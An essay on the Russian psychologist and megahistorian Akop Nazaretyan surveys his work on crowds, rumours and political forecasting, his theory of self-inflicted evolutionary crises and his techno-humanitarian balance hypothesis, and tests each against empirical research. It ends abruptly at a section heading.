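# Akop Nazaretyan: from social psychology to Russian megahistory

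## Training, academic posts and work on crowds and political conflict

Akop Pogosovich Nazaretyan (5 May 1948 – 15 February 2019) was a Russian psychologist and philosopher of Armenian descent. He worked first on crowds, rumours and political conflict. From about 1990 he also developed a theory of evolution from the Big Bang to the human future, which brought him a following well outside psychology.

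The theory belongs to Big History, which combines cosmology, biology and human history into a single account of the past from the Big Bang to the present. Nazaretyan preferred the Russian names, megahistory or Universal History. He also drew on synergetics, the study of how order arises without outside control in systems far from equilibrium. A standard example is a pan of oil that forms regular rolling cells when heated from below, without being stirred. Like many Russian scholars, Nazaretyan treated synergetics as a general method for the social sciences too.

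Nazaretyan's friend, the physicist Alexander Panov (2019), explains in *A. P. Nazaretyan and Universal Evolution* how Nazaretyan moved from studying crowds to studying the cosmos. Nazaretyan was a psychologist by education and first profession, and he began by studying the human mind. This led him to ask how nature could have produced anything as ordered as a mind when, by the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. An answer had to cover the evolution of life, and then of the matter that came before life, and by the time of his 1991 book *Intelligence in the Universe* he had followed the question back to the Big Bang. Panov took up these subjects only in 2002, so he reconstructed this history from the 1991 book and later conversations.

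### Degrees and posts

Nazaretyan held a candidate's degree in psychology, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and a doctorate in philosophy, which is a second, higher degree in the Russian system. The available record doesn't show where he studied, what his dissertations were about or who employed him in Soviet times. In their obituary of him in *Nonlinear Personality*, Ionesov, Akopov and two colleagues in the Volga city of Samara remember how warmly he spoke of Moscow in the 1960s, during the political thaw, when he was in his teens and early twenties. He may have been a student there, but they don't say so.

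Nazaretyan's later posts are better documented, though mostly without dates. He was a chief researcher at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he led a centre for megahistory and forecasting, and he edited a journal of historical psychology. He taught for about fifteen years at Dubna University, north of Moscow, which made him an honorary professor. He also worked at the Russian Academy of Public Administration, a school for state officials. His rank at Moscow State University is less certain. *Nazaretyan, Akop P.*, an author page on the website of journals that published him, lists him as a full professor there and credits him with more than 300 publications. Bagdasaryan, who wrote about his life, says only that he lectured there.

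Ionesov and colleagues add that Nazaretyan was a member of the Tsiolkovsky Academy of Cosmonautics and the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences. The latter is a public association, separate from the state's Russian Academy of Sciences but easily confused with it, and membership is weak evidence of a scholar's standing.

### The guerrilla stories

Several people who knew Nazaretyan describe an earlier, more dangerous career. Shimon, a colleague, writes that Nazaretyan spent twenty years in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East psychologically preparing guerrillas and underground fighters. Karnatskaya and Sun Yue also mention a guerrilla past. Ionesov and colleagues write that the particular nature of his work often took him to Latin America and that he looked back on those trips with some sentiment, but they don't say what the work was or who employed him.

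All of this comes from friends' recollections, some of which presumably rest on what Nazaretyan told them. No known service record or contemporary report confirms it. The story is plausible, since the Soviet Union did train fighters from foreign liberation movements, some of them at a camp in Crimea. But Nazaretyan turned twenty-two in 1970 and published *Intelligence in the Universe* in 1991, so twenty years of continuous service would have filled almost his whole Soviet working life, and he would have had to study and write a long theoretical book at the same time. If the figure is right at all, repeated trips over two decades seem likelier than an unbroken posting.

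If the story were true, it would matter for his work, because preparing underground fighters would have given him first-hand experience of crowds, fear and rumour. His lectures on those subjects are practical.

### How a crowd forms and how to calm it

The lectures came out in 2001, 2003 and 2005. *Nazaretyan, Akop P.* gives their English title as *Aggressive Crowds, Mass Panic, and Rumors*. Nazaretyan defines a crowd as a group of people who share a centre of attention and an emotional state, but have no common goal and no organisation that gives each a role. People who gather round a car accident are therefore a crowd, while a platoon on parade is not.

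Onlookers become more dangerous through a process that the American sociologist Herbert Blumer, writing in 1939, called circular reaction. One person's anger shows in the face and voice. The people nearby catch it and show it in turn, and the first person sees their anger and grows angrier. With each round the members of the crowd pay less attention to anything outside it. Nazaretyan kept this idea at the centre of his account, and in his 2007 book he still wrote that emotional resonance sets off mass unrest.

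He also adopted Blumer's four kinds of crowd. A casual crowd watches an accident; a conventional crowd watches a match and follows the customs of the occasion; an expressive crowd chants, dances or mourns together; an acting crowd attacks, flees or loots. In the lectures he stressed how easily one kind changes into another. Football supporters can become rioters within minutes, and with luck the change can be reversed.

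Most of the advice on calming a crowd follows from this. An organiser or police officer should try to turn an acting crowd into a milder kind, usually by drawing its attention to something striking elsewhere. Another method is to remove anonymity, for instance by placing cameras in plain view, because people act more cautiously when they expect to be recognised. In a panic, the first moments matter most. A loud, simple instruction or a song that everyone knows may give people something to follow before the fear spreads.

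The theory behind this advice, circular reaction, descends from the older idea that emotion spreads through a crowd like an infection and overrides individual judgement. In *Psychology of Mass Behaviour*, Zhuravlev and Sosnin (2014) judged the classical theories of this kind, those of Gustave Le Bon, Gabriel Tarde and Sigmund Freud, no longer adequate to explain mass behaviour. They found that these theories showed a marked psychological determinism and drew too sharp a contrast between how a person acts alone and in a mass. They were criticising the classical theories rather than Nazaretyan's, but some of the criticism also applies to his because it centres on contagion.

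Field studies point the same way. In *The St. Pauls' Riot*, Stephen Reicher (1984) reconstructed a 1980 riot in Bristol and found that the crowd had chosen its targets. People attacked the police and certain institutions, stayed within their own neighbourhood and mostly left homes and local shops alone. Pure contagion does not predict this restraint. If rioters act on a shared idea of who they are and who has wronged them, a distraction may quiet them for an evening without resolving the quarrel. These findings may weaken the theory more than the practical advice, because a visible camera may well deter a rioter whichever account is right.

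### Rumours

Nazaretyan treats rumour as the second force that makes a crowd, since it can bring people together who have not yet met and give them the same fear in advance. His explanation uses two conditions: people must care about the subject, and they must lack reliable information about it. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman (1947), in *The Psychology of Rumor*, had put the same thought as a rough formula:

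R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i the importance of the subject to the people concerned and a the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no rumour if either is zero, however large the other is. If a town's water suddenly tastes strange, rumours will spread by the afternoon. If the waterworks then publishes a test result that people believe, the ambiguity falls towards zero and the rumours die down, even though the water matters to people as much as before.

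The lectures classify rumours by the emotion they express as well as by their accuracy. Some express a wish (the war will end by spring), some a fear (the shops will run out of bread), and some hatred of a particular group. Rumours of hatred are the most likely to precede violence. As a rumour spreads, tellers drop details, exaggerate the few that remain and bring the story closer to what their listeners already believe.

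Nazaretyan offers two tactics against a rumour already in circulation. In a frontal attack, the authorities repeat the story openly and refute it. In a flanking attack, they never mention it but supply plenty of news that contradicts it. The frontal attack works only if the audience trusts the speaker; otherwise it spreads the rumour to people who had not heard it. The best protection is therefore a reputation for honesty earned before the panic. Later psychologists complicated the formula. Ralph Rosnow's *Inside Rumor* (1991) gave anxiety a large role of its own, which suggests that facts alone may not be enough for frightened people.

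### Why unrest can follow good years

Nazaretyan's work on crowds and rumours deals with how an outburst spreads. To explain why a country becomes ready for one, he used a model by the American political scientist James Davies (spelled "Davis" in Nazaretyan's 2007 book). Davies set it out in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), using Dorr's Rebellion of 1842 in Rhode Island, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. He argued that the poorest people seldom revolt, because staying alive takes all their energy. Revolt becomes likely when a long period of improvement raises people's expectations and a short, sharp reversal then opens a gap between what they expect and what they get.

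Suppose average income in a country starts at 100 and grows by 5 per cent a year for ten years, reaching about 163. People have come to count on 5 per cent growth, so they expect about 180 two years later. Instead, a slump cuts income by 8 per cent in each of those years, to 138. Income is still 38 per cent higher than at the start, but it is 23 per cent lower than people had expected. In a neighbouring country where income stayed at 100 throughout and nobody expected it to change, there is no gap between expected and actual income.

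The reversal matters, but people can easily leave it out when they retell the model. If growth slows to 1 per cent, income after the same two years is about 166 and the gap is only 7 or 8 per cent. Rising expectations alone produce some disappointment, but Davies thought the danger came from the fall in income.

The main objection is that nobody measures the expectations, and researchers usually infer them after the revolt. This makes the model almost impossible to refute, because they can conclude that the gap was intolerable if people rebelled and bearable if they didn't. Davies also started from revolutions that had happened, although many booms have ended in slumps without one, as the American boom did after 1929, a case he discussed himself. David Snyder and Charles Tilly (1972), in *Hardship and Collective Violence in France*, looked at every year from 1830 to 1960 instead of only the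 famous ones. They found that changes in prices and industrial output did not account for the rise and fall of collective violence, and that government repression and the struggle for national power explained it better. Tilly thought that some group always has a grievance, but only sometimes has the organisation and opportunity to act.

### Election campaigns and the oil workers of Mangystau

Nazaretyan was a paid adviser as well as a teacher. In *About Akop Nazaretyan with Love*, the psychologist Irina Osadcheva recalls that she and Nazaretyan worked together on political campaigns and ran many public opinion surveys, and that he spoke to regional leaders as well as to students and scholars. She calls his forecasts accurate and deep. She writes that matters went well and at little cost when leaders took his recommendations, but that in some cases they ignored him and serious social trouble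 followed, including deaths.

This strong claim comes from Osadcheva, a friend of Nazaretyan who calls herself his pupil. She names no campaign, region or forecast, so nobody can check it. Even if every case went as she remembers, leaders who listen to a psychologist before a crisis are probably more careful in other ways too, and their regions might have stayed calm without him.

Nazaretyan took part in surveys of oil workers in Mangystau, a region of western Kazakhstan on the Caspian Sea, after the violence there in 2011. Workers in the oil town of Zhanaozen had gone on strike over pay that May, and their employer dismissed hundreds of them. On 16 December, the twentieth anniversary of Kazakhstan's independence, police opened fire on protesters and killed at least fourteen people.

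The case shows how Davies and Tilly differ. Oil workers earned well by Kazakh standards, so poverty is a poor explanation, and a gap between their pay and what they thought they were owed from the oil is a natural explanation. But the men also shared an employer, had seven months of practice in acting together and had a recent grievance in the dismissals, which are the conditions Tilly would look for. Researchers can survey workers afterwards about what they had hoped for, but the shooting will have affected the answers. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to have asked the same workers the same questions before the strike, and to have asked workers in a quiet oil town as well.

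### States of mind in political forecasting

Late in life, Nazaretyan generalized from this experience in *Psychology in political forecasting* (2017), arguing that analysts habitually exaggerate economic and resource factors and that their forecasts go wrong as a result. In his view, the decisive causes are mostly mental, such as swings in mass consciousness or the ambition and talent of leaders. He allows that economics and politics move together in quiet times, but argues that they diverge as a crisis approaches, so economic indicators become misleading when a government most needs them.

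Nazaretyan also claims that mental causes have grown more important throughout human history, to the point that in this century worldviews, values and meanings will determine whether civilisation survives. When the Samara scholars asked him in 2013 what could save culture in the twenty-first century, he answered that people had to overcome the inertia of religious and quasi-religious ideologies, which divide the world into "them" and "us". Panov recalls that Nazaretyan privately dismissed hostility between religions, races and states as a feud of totems.

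There is good evidence for Nazaretyan's view of leaders. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied rulers who died in office from natural causes or accidents, which made the timing of the change in leadership close to random. Economic growth shifted after such deaths, especially in autocracies. In these cases individual leaders affected the economy, which is the reverse of the causal order Nazaretyan complained of.

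The evidence gives less support to Nazaretyan's ideas about mass moods. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) identified countries heading for civil war or the collapse of a regime two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. They used the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and state discrimination against minorities. Only infant mortality is a proxy for economic conditions, and the type of regime was the strongest predictor, which gives some support to Nazaretyan's view that economics is overrated. But the model forecast well without any measure of expectations, values or public feeling. Moods may still determine the month in which a fragile country breaks down, which a two-year forecast does not cover. To show this, a forecaster would have to measure the mood and publish a prediction before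 the event.

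## The 1991 book "Intelligence in the Universe" and the theory of evolutionary crises

Nazaretyan's view that mental causes grow more important through history is part of a larger theory he set out in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991). In *The Mid-Twenty-First Century*, Nazaretyan (2013) later picked out two of the 1991 book's claims. The first was that a creative mind can in principle solve technical problems of any size, so nobody can rule out minds eventually controlling processes on the scale of galaxies. The second was that civilisations on different planets undergo a "universal natural selection", in which only those that survive the crises they create will matter in the wider universe.

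He based the claim about technical problems on the psychology of problem-solving. People often treat a feature of a problem as fixed until they find a broader model in which they can change it. Nazaretyan (2005), in *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History*, added that the laws of nature, as the nineteenth century understood them, had seemed to forbid most twentieth-century inventions. This overstates the case. Prominent physicists did dismiss heavier-than-air flight, but no law of physics ruled it out, and the prohibitions that did follow from physical law, such as the one on perpetual motion machines, still stand.

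The claim about selection requires an explanation of how a system enters and leaves a crisis. Panov regards this explanation as the core of Nazaretyan's theory of evolution.

### Why order grows

In *Mega-Evolution and Big History*, Nazaretyan quotes the French writer Roger Caillois on the puzzle behind the book: "Clausius and Darwin cannot both be right". The physicist Rudolf Clausius gave the second law of thermodynamics its classic form and concluded that the universe was running down, whereas Darwin described a history in which simple organisms gave rise to complex ones.

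The usual way out is that the law forbids a fall in disorder only in an isolated system, and living things aren't isolated. The Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine split the change in a system's entropy, the physical measure of its disorder, into two parts:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS, where dᵢS ≥ 0

Here dᵢS is the entropy that the system produces, which is never negative, and dₑS is the entropy that it exchanges with its surroundings, which can be negative. A system keeps its order if it exports entropy at least as fast as it produces it, as a refrigerator does by releasing heat into the kitchen.

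Nazaretyan took the idea from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who wrote in the 1940s that organisms maintain their order by creating disorder elsewhere, and from the Soviet biophysicist Ervin Bauer. Bauer called the result sustainable non-equilibrium. A system in this state, such as a cell or a society, keeps its order by constantly working against decay, and a cell that stops this work dies.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why order should increase, which Panov (2023), in *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research*, gives as Nazaretyan's other starting question. Natural selection explains why organisms suit their surroundings, but a well-adapted organism need not be complex. Bacteria have survived for billions of years without becoming complex animals, and tapeworms, which are well adapted to life in an intestine, have lost their own gut.

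### How a crisis can produce complexity

Nazaretyan's answer starts from the damage a system does while keeping itself in order. Yeast in a vat of grape juice is a simple example. It feeds on the sugar, multiplies and gives off alcohol. The more yeast there is, the faster the alcohol builds up, until at around 15 per cent it kills the yeast.

Nazaretyan calls this an endo-exogenous crisis, because the threat comes from the system's surroundings but results from the system's own activity. In *Beyond ideologies*, he distinguishes it from an exogenous crisis, which happens regardless of what the system does (a change in the sun, a shift in climate, the appearance of new warrior nomads), and from an endogenous crisis, in which an internal programme runs its course, as in the ageing of an animal. He thought that endo-exogenous crises had produced most of what was new in evolution. A plausible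 reason is that survivors of an outside shock can go back to their old habits once it passes, whereas if the habits themselves caused the damage, going back to them will cause it again.

If the system cannot move somewhere new, it either collapses or finds a way of living that yields more useful product for each unit of destruction. Nazaretyan calls this ratio specific productivity, and he says that raising it always requires more complex organisation and more "intelligence". By 2013 he had added another outcome, in which the system oscillates without collapsing or advancing, as the numbers of foxes and rabbits do in simple predator-prey models. Systems in this scheme act only to preserve themselves. Most fail, but over a long enough time the successes add up to what looks like progress.

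The word "always" is the weak point. The historian I. N. Ionov points out in *Historicity and Universal Evolutionism* (2018) that the Russian biologist Alexei Severtsov had argued in 1925 that a lineage can also succeed through modest adaptation or even by becoming simpler, as the tapeworm did. In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould offered a rival explanation that needs no crises. He argued that life began close to the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so random change could greatly increase complexity but hardly reduce it. The maximum complexity of life would then rise over time even if nothing favoured complexity, and most life would remain bacterial, as it has.

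Nazaretyan accepted part of this picture. He wrote that evolution narrows like a cone, with only a small share of matter reaching each new stage. But his theory, unlike Gould's, predicts that the great jumps in complexity follow damage that life or society has done to its own surroundings. Geologists and archaeologists would have to check whether they did.

### Where solutions come from and what they cost

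A species or society in a crisis has little time to invent a remedy. According to Nazaretyan's rule of redundant diversity, the remedy comes from existing variants that were useless or slightly harmful before the crisis. The more of these a system has accumulated in quiet times, the better its chances. He saw this rule as a special case of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, under Ashby's law, a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with.

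A classic experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, reported in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), supports the rule. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed them to a lethal virus. Most cultures had few survivors or none, but some had very many, because in those a resistant mutant had appeared early and multiplied before the virus arrived. If the virus had caused the resistance, each culture should have had a similar number of survivors. But bacteria often resist this virus by losing the surface protein it latches on to, so the variant that survives a crisis may be slightly simpler than the ones that die.

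According to Nazaretyan's law of delayed dysfunction, every solution eventually causes a new crisis, because a more complex system does more work to maintain itself and so does more damage around it. Panov adds that the new crisis should therefore come sooner, which would make evolution accelerate. He also says that a solution's bad consequences need not arrive in the next crisis. His example is farming, which by his account saved the hunters of the Old Stone Age and led to a severe agrarian crisis in the late Middle Ages, with other crises in between. Allowing an interval of some ten thousand years makes the law very hard to refute, since almost any long-lived practice will be connected with some trouble by then.

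The law of hierarchical compensations describes what a system must give up to progress. Nazaretyan worked on it in the 1980s with Evgeny Sedov, a specialist in information theory, and formulated it in 1993 in a preface to an article published after Sedov's death. Nazaretyan proposed calling it Sedov's law; Panov calls it the Sedov–Nazaretyan law. According to the law, variety at the upper level of a hierarchy grows because variety at the lower levels is restricted, and growing variety at the lower levels destroys the level above. For example, a language allows only some combinations of sounds, which lets its speakers build thousands of recognisable words. Similarly, drivers can travel almost anywhere because they all keep to the same side of the road, and the whole traffic system would fail if each driver chose a side.

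These examples work well because sounds are parts of words and drivers are parts of traffic. Panov's biological examples are different. He says that complex cells sharply reduced the diversity of bacteria and that modern civilisation is reducing the diversity of animals. The second claim is certainly true, but wild animals are not parts of civilisation. Bacteria are still far more varied in their chemistry than plants and animals, and no fossil record shows how many kinds there were before complex cells appeared.

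### The oxygen crisis

Panov and Nazaretyan both use the early atmosphere as their main biological example. In Panov's version, the first living things were prokaryotes, small cells without a nucleus, which appeared about 4 billion years ago. They gave off oxygen, which was poisonous to them, and about 1.5 billion years ago the air held so much of it that they began to die out or retreat to places without oxygen. Eukaryotes, the larger cells with a nucleus from which plants and animals descend, needed oxygen. They had already existed for 500 million years or more in marginal places, perhaps around oxygen bubbles in mats of bacteria, and they now became dominant.

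Panov's date for the rise of oxygen is wrong by most of a billion years. In *Atmospheric Influence of Earth's Earliest Sulfur Cycle* (2000), James Farquhar, Huiming Bao and Mark Thiemens reported that very old rocks contain a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms when the air has almost no oxygen. The pattern disappears from rocks younger than about 2.4 to 2.3 billion years, so geologists place the first great rise of oxygen there. A second large rise came between about 800 and 540 million years ago. Panov's date falls between the two, when oxygen stayed low. He also calls the event the Neoproterozoic revolution, although the Neoproterozoic era began only a billion years ago.

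The correction separates the crisis in time from its supposed solution. The oldest widely accepted eukaryote fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. In *The Rise of Algae in Cryogenian Oceans and the Emergence of Animals* (2017), Jochen Brocks and colleagues used traces of fat molecules in rocks to show that eukaryotic algae became abundant in the sea only around 650 million years ago. That was more than one and a half billion years after the first rise of oxygen, too late to have resolved the crisis.

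It is also unclear that the microbes that caused the crisis were the ones harmed by it. In *Beyond ideologies*, Nazaretyan writes that cyanobacteria, the microbes that released the oxygen, suffered a mass extinction because of it. Cyanobacteria still flourish, and one of them, *Prochlorococcus*, is the most numerous photosynthetic organism in the ocean. The oxygen probably harmed other microbes, which could not tolerate it. One can still call the crisis self-inflicted if one treats the biosphere as a single system, and there is some support for that. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *The Paleoproterozoic Snowball Earth* (2005) that the new oxygen destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm and so froze most of its surface, which would have hurt nearly everything alive. Geologists still dispute the order of events.

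The case supports the rule of redundant diversity better. In *The Evolution of Oxygen-Utilizing Enzymes Suggests Early Biosphere Oxygenation* (2021), Jagoda Jabłońska and Dan Tawfik traced most families of enzymes that use oxygen back to about 3.1 billion years ago, long before the gas built up in the air. Bacteria were thus the first to use oxygen. Eukaryotes acquired most of their ability to breathe it by absorbing one such bacterium, whose descendants are the mitochondria in our cells.

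### From hunting to farming

The human example follows the same pattern. By the end of the Upper Palaeolithic, which Panov dates from 40,000 to 12,000 years ago, people hunted so well that they destroyed all the large animals they lived on. Famine followed, and the population fell several-fold. Some groups already kept dogs and grew a few plants, mainly for ritual, and during the crisis these practices became the basis of a new economy. In 2013 Nazaretyan dismissed as groundless attempts to blame outside catastrophes for the extinctions and the start of farming.

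Researchers still disagree about why the large animals died out. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014), in *Global Late Quaternary Megafauna Extinctions Linked to Humans, Not Climate Change*, mapped the loss of 177 species of large mammal. They found that the history of human settlement explained the pattern much better than climate, though climate had some effect in Eurasia. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change, Not Human Population Growth, Correlates with Late Quaternary Megafauna Declines in North America*, estimated the numbers of people and animals from radiocarbon dates and found that the animals' decline correlated with changes in temperature. The number of dated bones only roughly reflects how many animals were alive, so the global pattern probably deserves more weight. It supports Nazaretyan on the role of hunters, but "all" is too strong, since Africa and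 southern Asia kept their elephants and rhinoceroses.

Even if hunters killed all the lost species, farming did not start where and when the theory suggests. Australia had lost most of its large animals by about 40,000 years ago, but its people went on living mainly by hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived. The theory fits the Middle East better, because hunters there caused their own shortage, though very slowly. In *Levantine Overkill* (2022), Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues found that the animals people hunted there became steadily smaller over 1.5 million years, from elephants down to gazelles, regardless of changes in climate.

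Evidence for the population crash is harder to find. In *MtDNA Analysis of Global Populations Support That Major Population Expansions Began before Neolithic Time*, Hong-Xiang Zheng and colleagues (2012) compared mitochondrial DNA from several continents. Their results suggest that human numbers were rising before farming began. Some regions may still have had centuries of decline that such data would miss.

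Climate also explains, as hunting doesn't, why people in several unconnected parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that the ice-age climate was too dry and unstable for crops, and that the air had too little carbon dioxide. On this view, people may have felt the shortage for a long time but been unable to relieve it by farming until the climate changed. Nazaretyan classifies crises as either external or self-inflicted, but the crisis that led to farming was probably partly both.

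Here too, the evidence better supports redundant diversity. Ainit Snir and colleagues found wild cereals together with the kinds of weeds that grow in tilled soil at Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee occupied 23,000 years ago. In *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (2015), they concluded that the inhabitants had tried growing plants on a small scale. The cereals were food, however, so the find does not support Panov's idea that early cultivation was mainly ritual.

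### What "entropy" means in this theory

Nazaretyan and Panov present the crisis as a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics, arguing that a system must export entropy and that its surroundings must therefore deteriorate. The first claim is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of energy into space as heat at a much lower temperature, which carries away some twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight brings in. A forest can therefore export entropy for thousands of years without ruining its soil. When living things do damage their surroundings, the cause is more specific, such as a poisonous gas or a resource they use faster than it renews.

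Nazaretyan uses "entropy" even more loosely when he writes about societies, where he usually means disorganisation. Physicists measure entropy in joules per kelvin, and two cities with the same population and fuel consumption produce about the same amount, even if one is peaceful and the other is on the edge of civil war. Nazaretyan gives no way of converting between social disorganisation and physical entropy.

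Nazaretyan replied to physicists that they leave out information. He cited the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that information is neither matter nor energy. Nazaretyan argued that complex systems can handle denser flows of energy because they have become "cleverer". His evidence was an index of brain development that the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky had used. If animals today score 1, those of 25 million years ago score 0.5 and those of 67 million years ago 0.25. The index suggests that brains have become more important, but it measures anatomy rather than information, which has an exact value only once someone has listed a system's possible states and their probabilities. Ionov thinks that universal evolutionism, the broader Russian school to which Nazaretyan's theory belongs, stays largely physicalist despite such additions, because it applies a natural scientist's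 idea of time to history.

Nazaretyan could have dropped the word and kept most of the theory. Specific productivity, his ratio of useful product to destruction, can be defined without thermodynamics. A researcher could estimate how much food a group of hunters and a group of farmers each obtained per square kilometre of habitat they damaged, and check whether the ratio rose after a crisis.

### Predicting a crisis or explaining it afterwards

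According to the theory, a society that recovers after damaging its land had enough redundant diversity, and one that collapses had too little. Unless someone measures the diversity beforehand, both outcomes count in the theory's favour.

Nazaretyan's idea of universal selection makes the difficulty worse. He believed that the great majority of planets with life drop out at some crisis, and that we can discuss the past only because every turning point on Earth went the right way. If so, our record would contain only escapes, whether they came from redundant diversity, outside help or luck. Ionov recalls a related warning from Yuri Lotman, a scholar of literature and culture, that a historian who knows the outcome will be tempted to treat an accident as a necessity.

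Panov concedes that the theory gives "a rather approximate qualitative picture" and needs more detail and critical analysis, though he calls it a reliable foundation. He defends it by saying that Nazaretyan built it inductively, generalising from known facts about life on Earth. Induction is a reasonable way to form a theory, but the facts that suggested the theory cannot independently test it. Panov's better argument is that Nazaretyan inferred the acceleration of evolution before anyone had calculated it. Nazaretyan also looked for measurable consequences in human history, where he thought such crises arise mainly when technology outgrows a culture's restraints.

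The idea of redundant diversity, at least, can be tested directly, because among similar systems in the same crisis, the more varied ones should do better. In *Biodiversity and Stability in Grasslands* (1994), David Tilman and John Downing reported that, among more than 200 plots of Minnesota grassland, those with more plant species lost less of their growth in the severe drought of 1988 and recovered more fully. That is what Nazaretyan would have expected, except that the drought came from outside and the plots that did well returned towards their earlier state without becoming more complex.

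## The techno-humanitarian balance and the evidence from violent deaths

Nazaretyan thought that most of the crises societies bring on themselves happen because their technology outgrows the habits, morals and laws that keep people from misusing it. He called the relation between technology and these restraints the techno-humanitarian balance, and discussed it throughout his main books from 1995 to 2010.

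### From the 1991 book to "Evolution of Non-Violence"

Bagdasaryan dates the hypothesis to 2001, when *Civilization Crises* came out. Panov dates it ten years earlier, noting that *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991) already contains a first version, called the "law of evolutionary correlations". Panov knew the 1991 book well and gives the exact name, so his date is the better one for the idea, though 2001 may still be right for the mature version. *Aggression, Morals and the Crises in World Cultural Development* (1995–96) appeared between the two books, and its title already joins the subjects that the hypothesis connects.

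*Civilization Crises* (second edition, 2004) placed the hypothesis within Universal History, and *Anthropology of Violence* (2007) applied it to killing. In *Book review*, Andrey Korotayev (2008) describes how the 2007 book moves from animal aggression to the first human restraints on it, and then through seven crises that ended well, which Nazaretyan called "optimistic tragedies". *Evolution of Non-Violence* (2010) made the case in English, a year before Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* brought the decline of violence to wide public attention.

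### The law and its formulas

Nazaretyan (2009) argues in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* that the more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better its restraints on behaviour must be if it is to survive. A society can fail to meet this condition. Panov states the law more strongly. He claims that restraints do catch up with technology, and that morality and technology evolve together. Nazaretyan also called it a law, but he conceded that its universality was still hypothetical.

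Nazaretyan started from Konrad Lorenz's argument in *On Aggression* (1963) that animals with dangerous natural weapons have strong instincts against using them on their own kind, while harmless animals have weak ones. The first toolmakers were "doves with hawk's beaks", harmless animals that had suddenly acquired sharp stones. Nazaretyan proposed that a neurotic fear of the dead, who might come back for revenge, gave a few groups their first artificial restraint. His evidence is that early humans cared for the disabled, which ordinary affection explains equally well. Lorenz's rule is also doubtful, since Nazaretyan himself reported that lions kill each other more often than humans do, relative to their numbers. But the hypothesis about societies doesn't depend on this account of its origins.

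He wrote the hypothesis as two formulas:

Sᵢ = f₁(R) / f₂(T), where T > 0

Sₑ = g(T, …)

Sᵢ is internal stability, a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making. Sₑ is external stability, its ability to withstand shocks from nature or from other peoples. R is the quality of cultural regulation, and T is the power of technology. R has at least three components: the complexity of the social organisation, of the culture's information, and of an average person's thinking.

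Suppose, for illustration, that f₁(R) = R and f₂(T) = T. A society with R = 10 and T = 5 then has an internal stability of 2. If a new weapon doubles T, stability falls to 1, and R has to reach 20 to restore it.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real society, because Nazaretyan never settled the functions or the units. In 2009 he described them as under consideration, and in *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics* (2014) he was still refining them. He also proposed to estimate internal stability by the number of catastrophes relative to population, which would give the least stable societies the highest scores. The formulas are best read as shorthand for the direction of each factor's effect.

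Nazaretyan's favourite illustration is a tribe of mountain Khmer who obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. In the 2009 version, they wiped out the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. The 2014 version omits the shooting of one another. He took the story from a 1994 article by two Russian ecologists. American bombing and civil war also drove people out of the Cambodian highlands in those years, so the carbines may not have been the main reason the tribe left.

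### Why stronger societies depend more on moods

A village without reserves may starve after one bad harvest, while a country with railways and grain stores can feed the affected district. Nazaretyan cites comparisons of natural disasters in which technologically advanced countries lose more property than others but fewer lives. But technological power also makes a society less "fool-proof", in his phrase, because human error can do more harm. Two angry men fighting with fists usually both survive, but with guns they may not, and a frightened head of state with missiles can kill millions.

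He adds that restraint tends to weaken just when a society needs more of it. A new technology brings easy victories, which make people feel omnipotent and eager for "small victorious wars". The Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko had found in experiments that emotional tension makes thinking cruder. Nazaretyan also used the Yerkes–Dodson law, under which strong motivation helps with simple tasks but hinders complex ones. R therefore falls as T rises. When the victories stop, the gap between expectation and reality that Davies described turns the aggression inward.

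Nazaretyan's example is the photographs of happy crowds in European capitals in August 1914. But in *The Spirit of 1914* (2000), Jeffrey Verhey found that the enthusiasm in Germany was strongest among educated city people, and that many others were anxious or grieving. The leaders' mood could still have mattered more than the country's.

Korotayev explains that Nazaretyan distinguished a menace, which is anything that can do harm, from a danger, which is the menace relative to people's readiness for it. A new weapon is most dangerous before people have learnt to fear it. Once values and institutions have adjusted, the most destructive weapons kill the fewest people and may even protect life, as Nazaretyan thought nuclear weapons had done by preventing a war between the superpowers. He therefore didn't conclude that people should give up dangerous technology.

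Road traffic is a good civilian example. In the United States, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the early 1920s, compared with a little over 1 now, although cars have become far more powerful. But drivers learnt from millions of separate accidents, and nobody can learn to manage nuclear war that way. The eighty years without one may owe something to luck.

Nazaretyan dismissed calls for disarmament as mostly counterproductive rhetoric. Korotayev, otherwise an admiring reviewer, calls this inference "very risky". Nazaretyan held that societies had always restored the balance by increasing restraint to match their technology, and that cutting back technology had worked only locally and temporarily. There are large exceptions. Countries have destroyed all declared stocks of chemical weapons, and they have far fewer nuclear warheads than in the 1980s. A treaty to destroy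 weapons is also a form of cultural regulation, so Nazaretyan's own theory gives little reason to dismiss it.

### Iron weapons and the moral teachers

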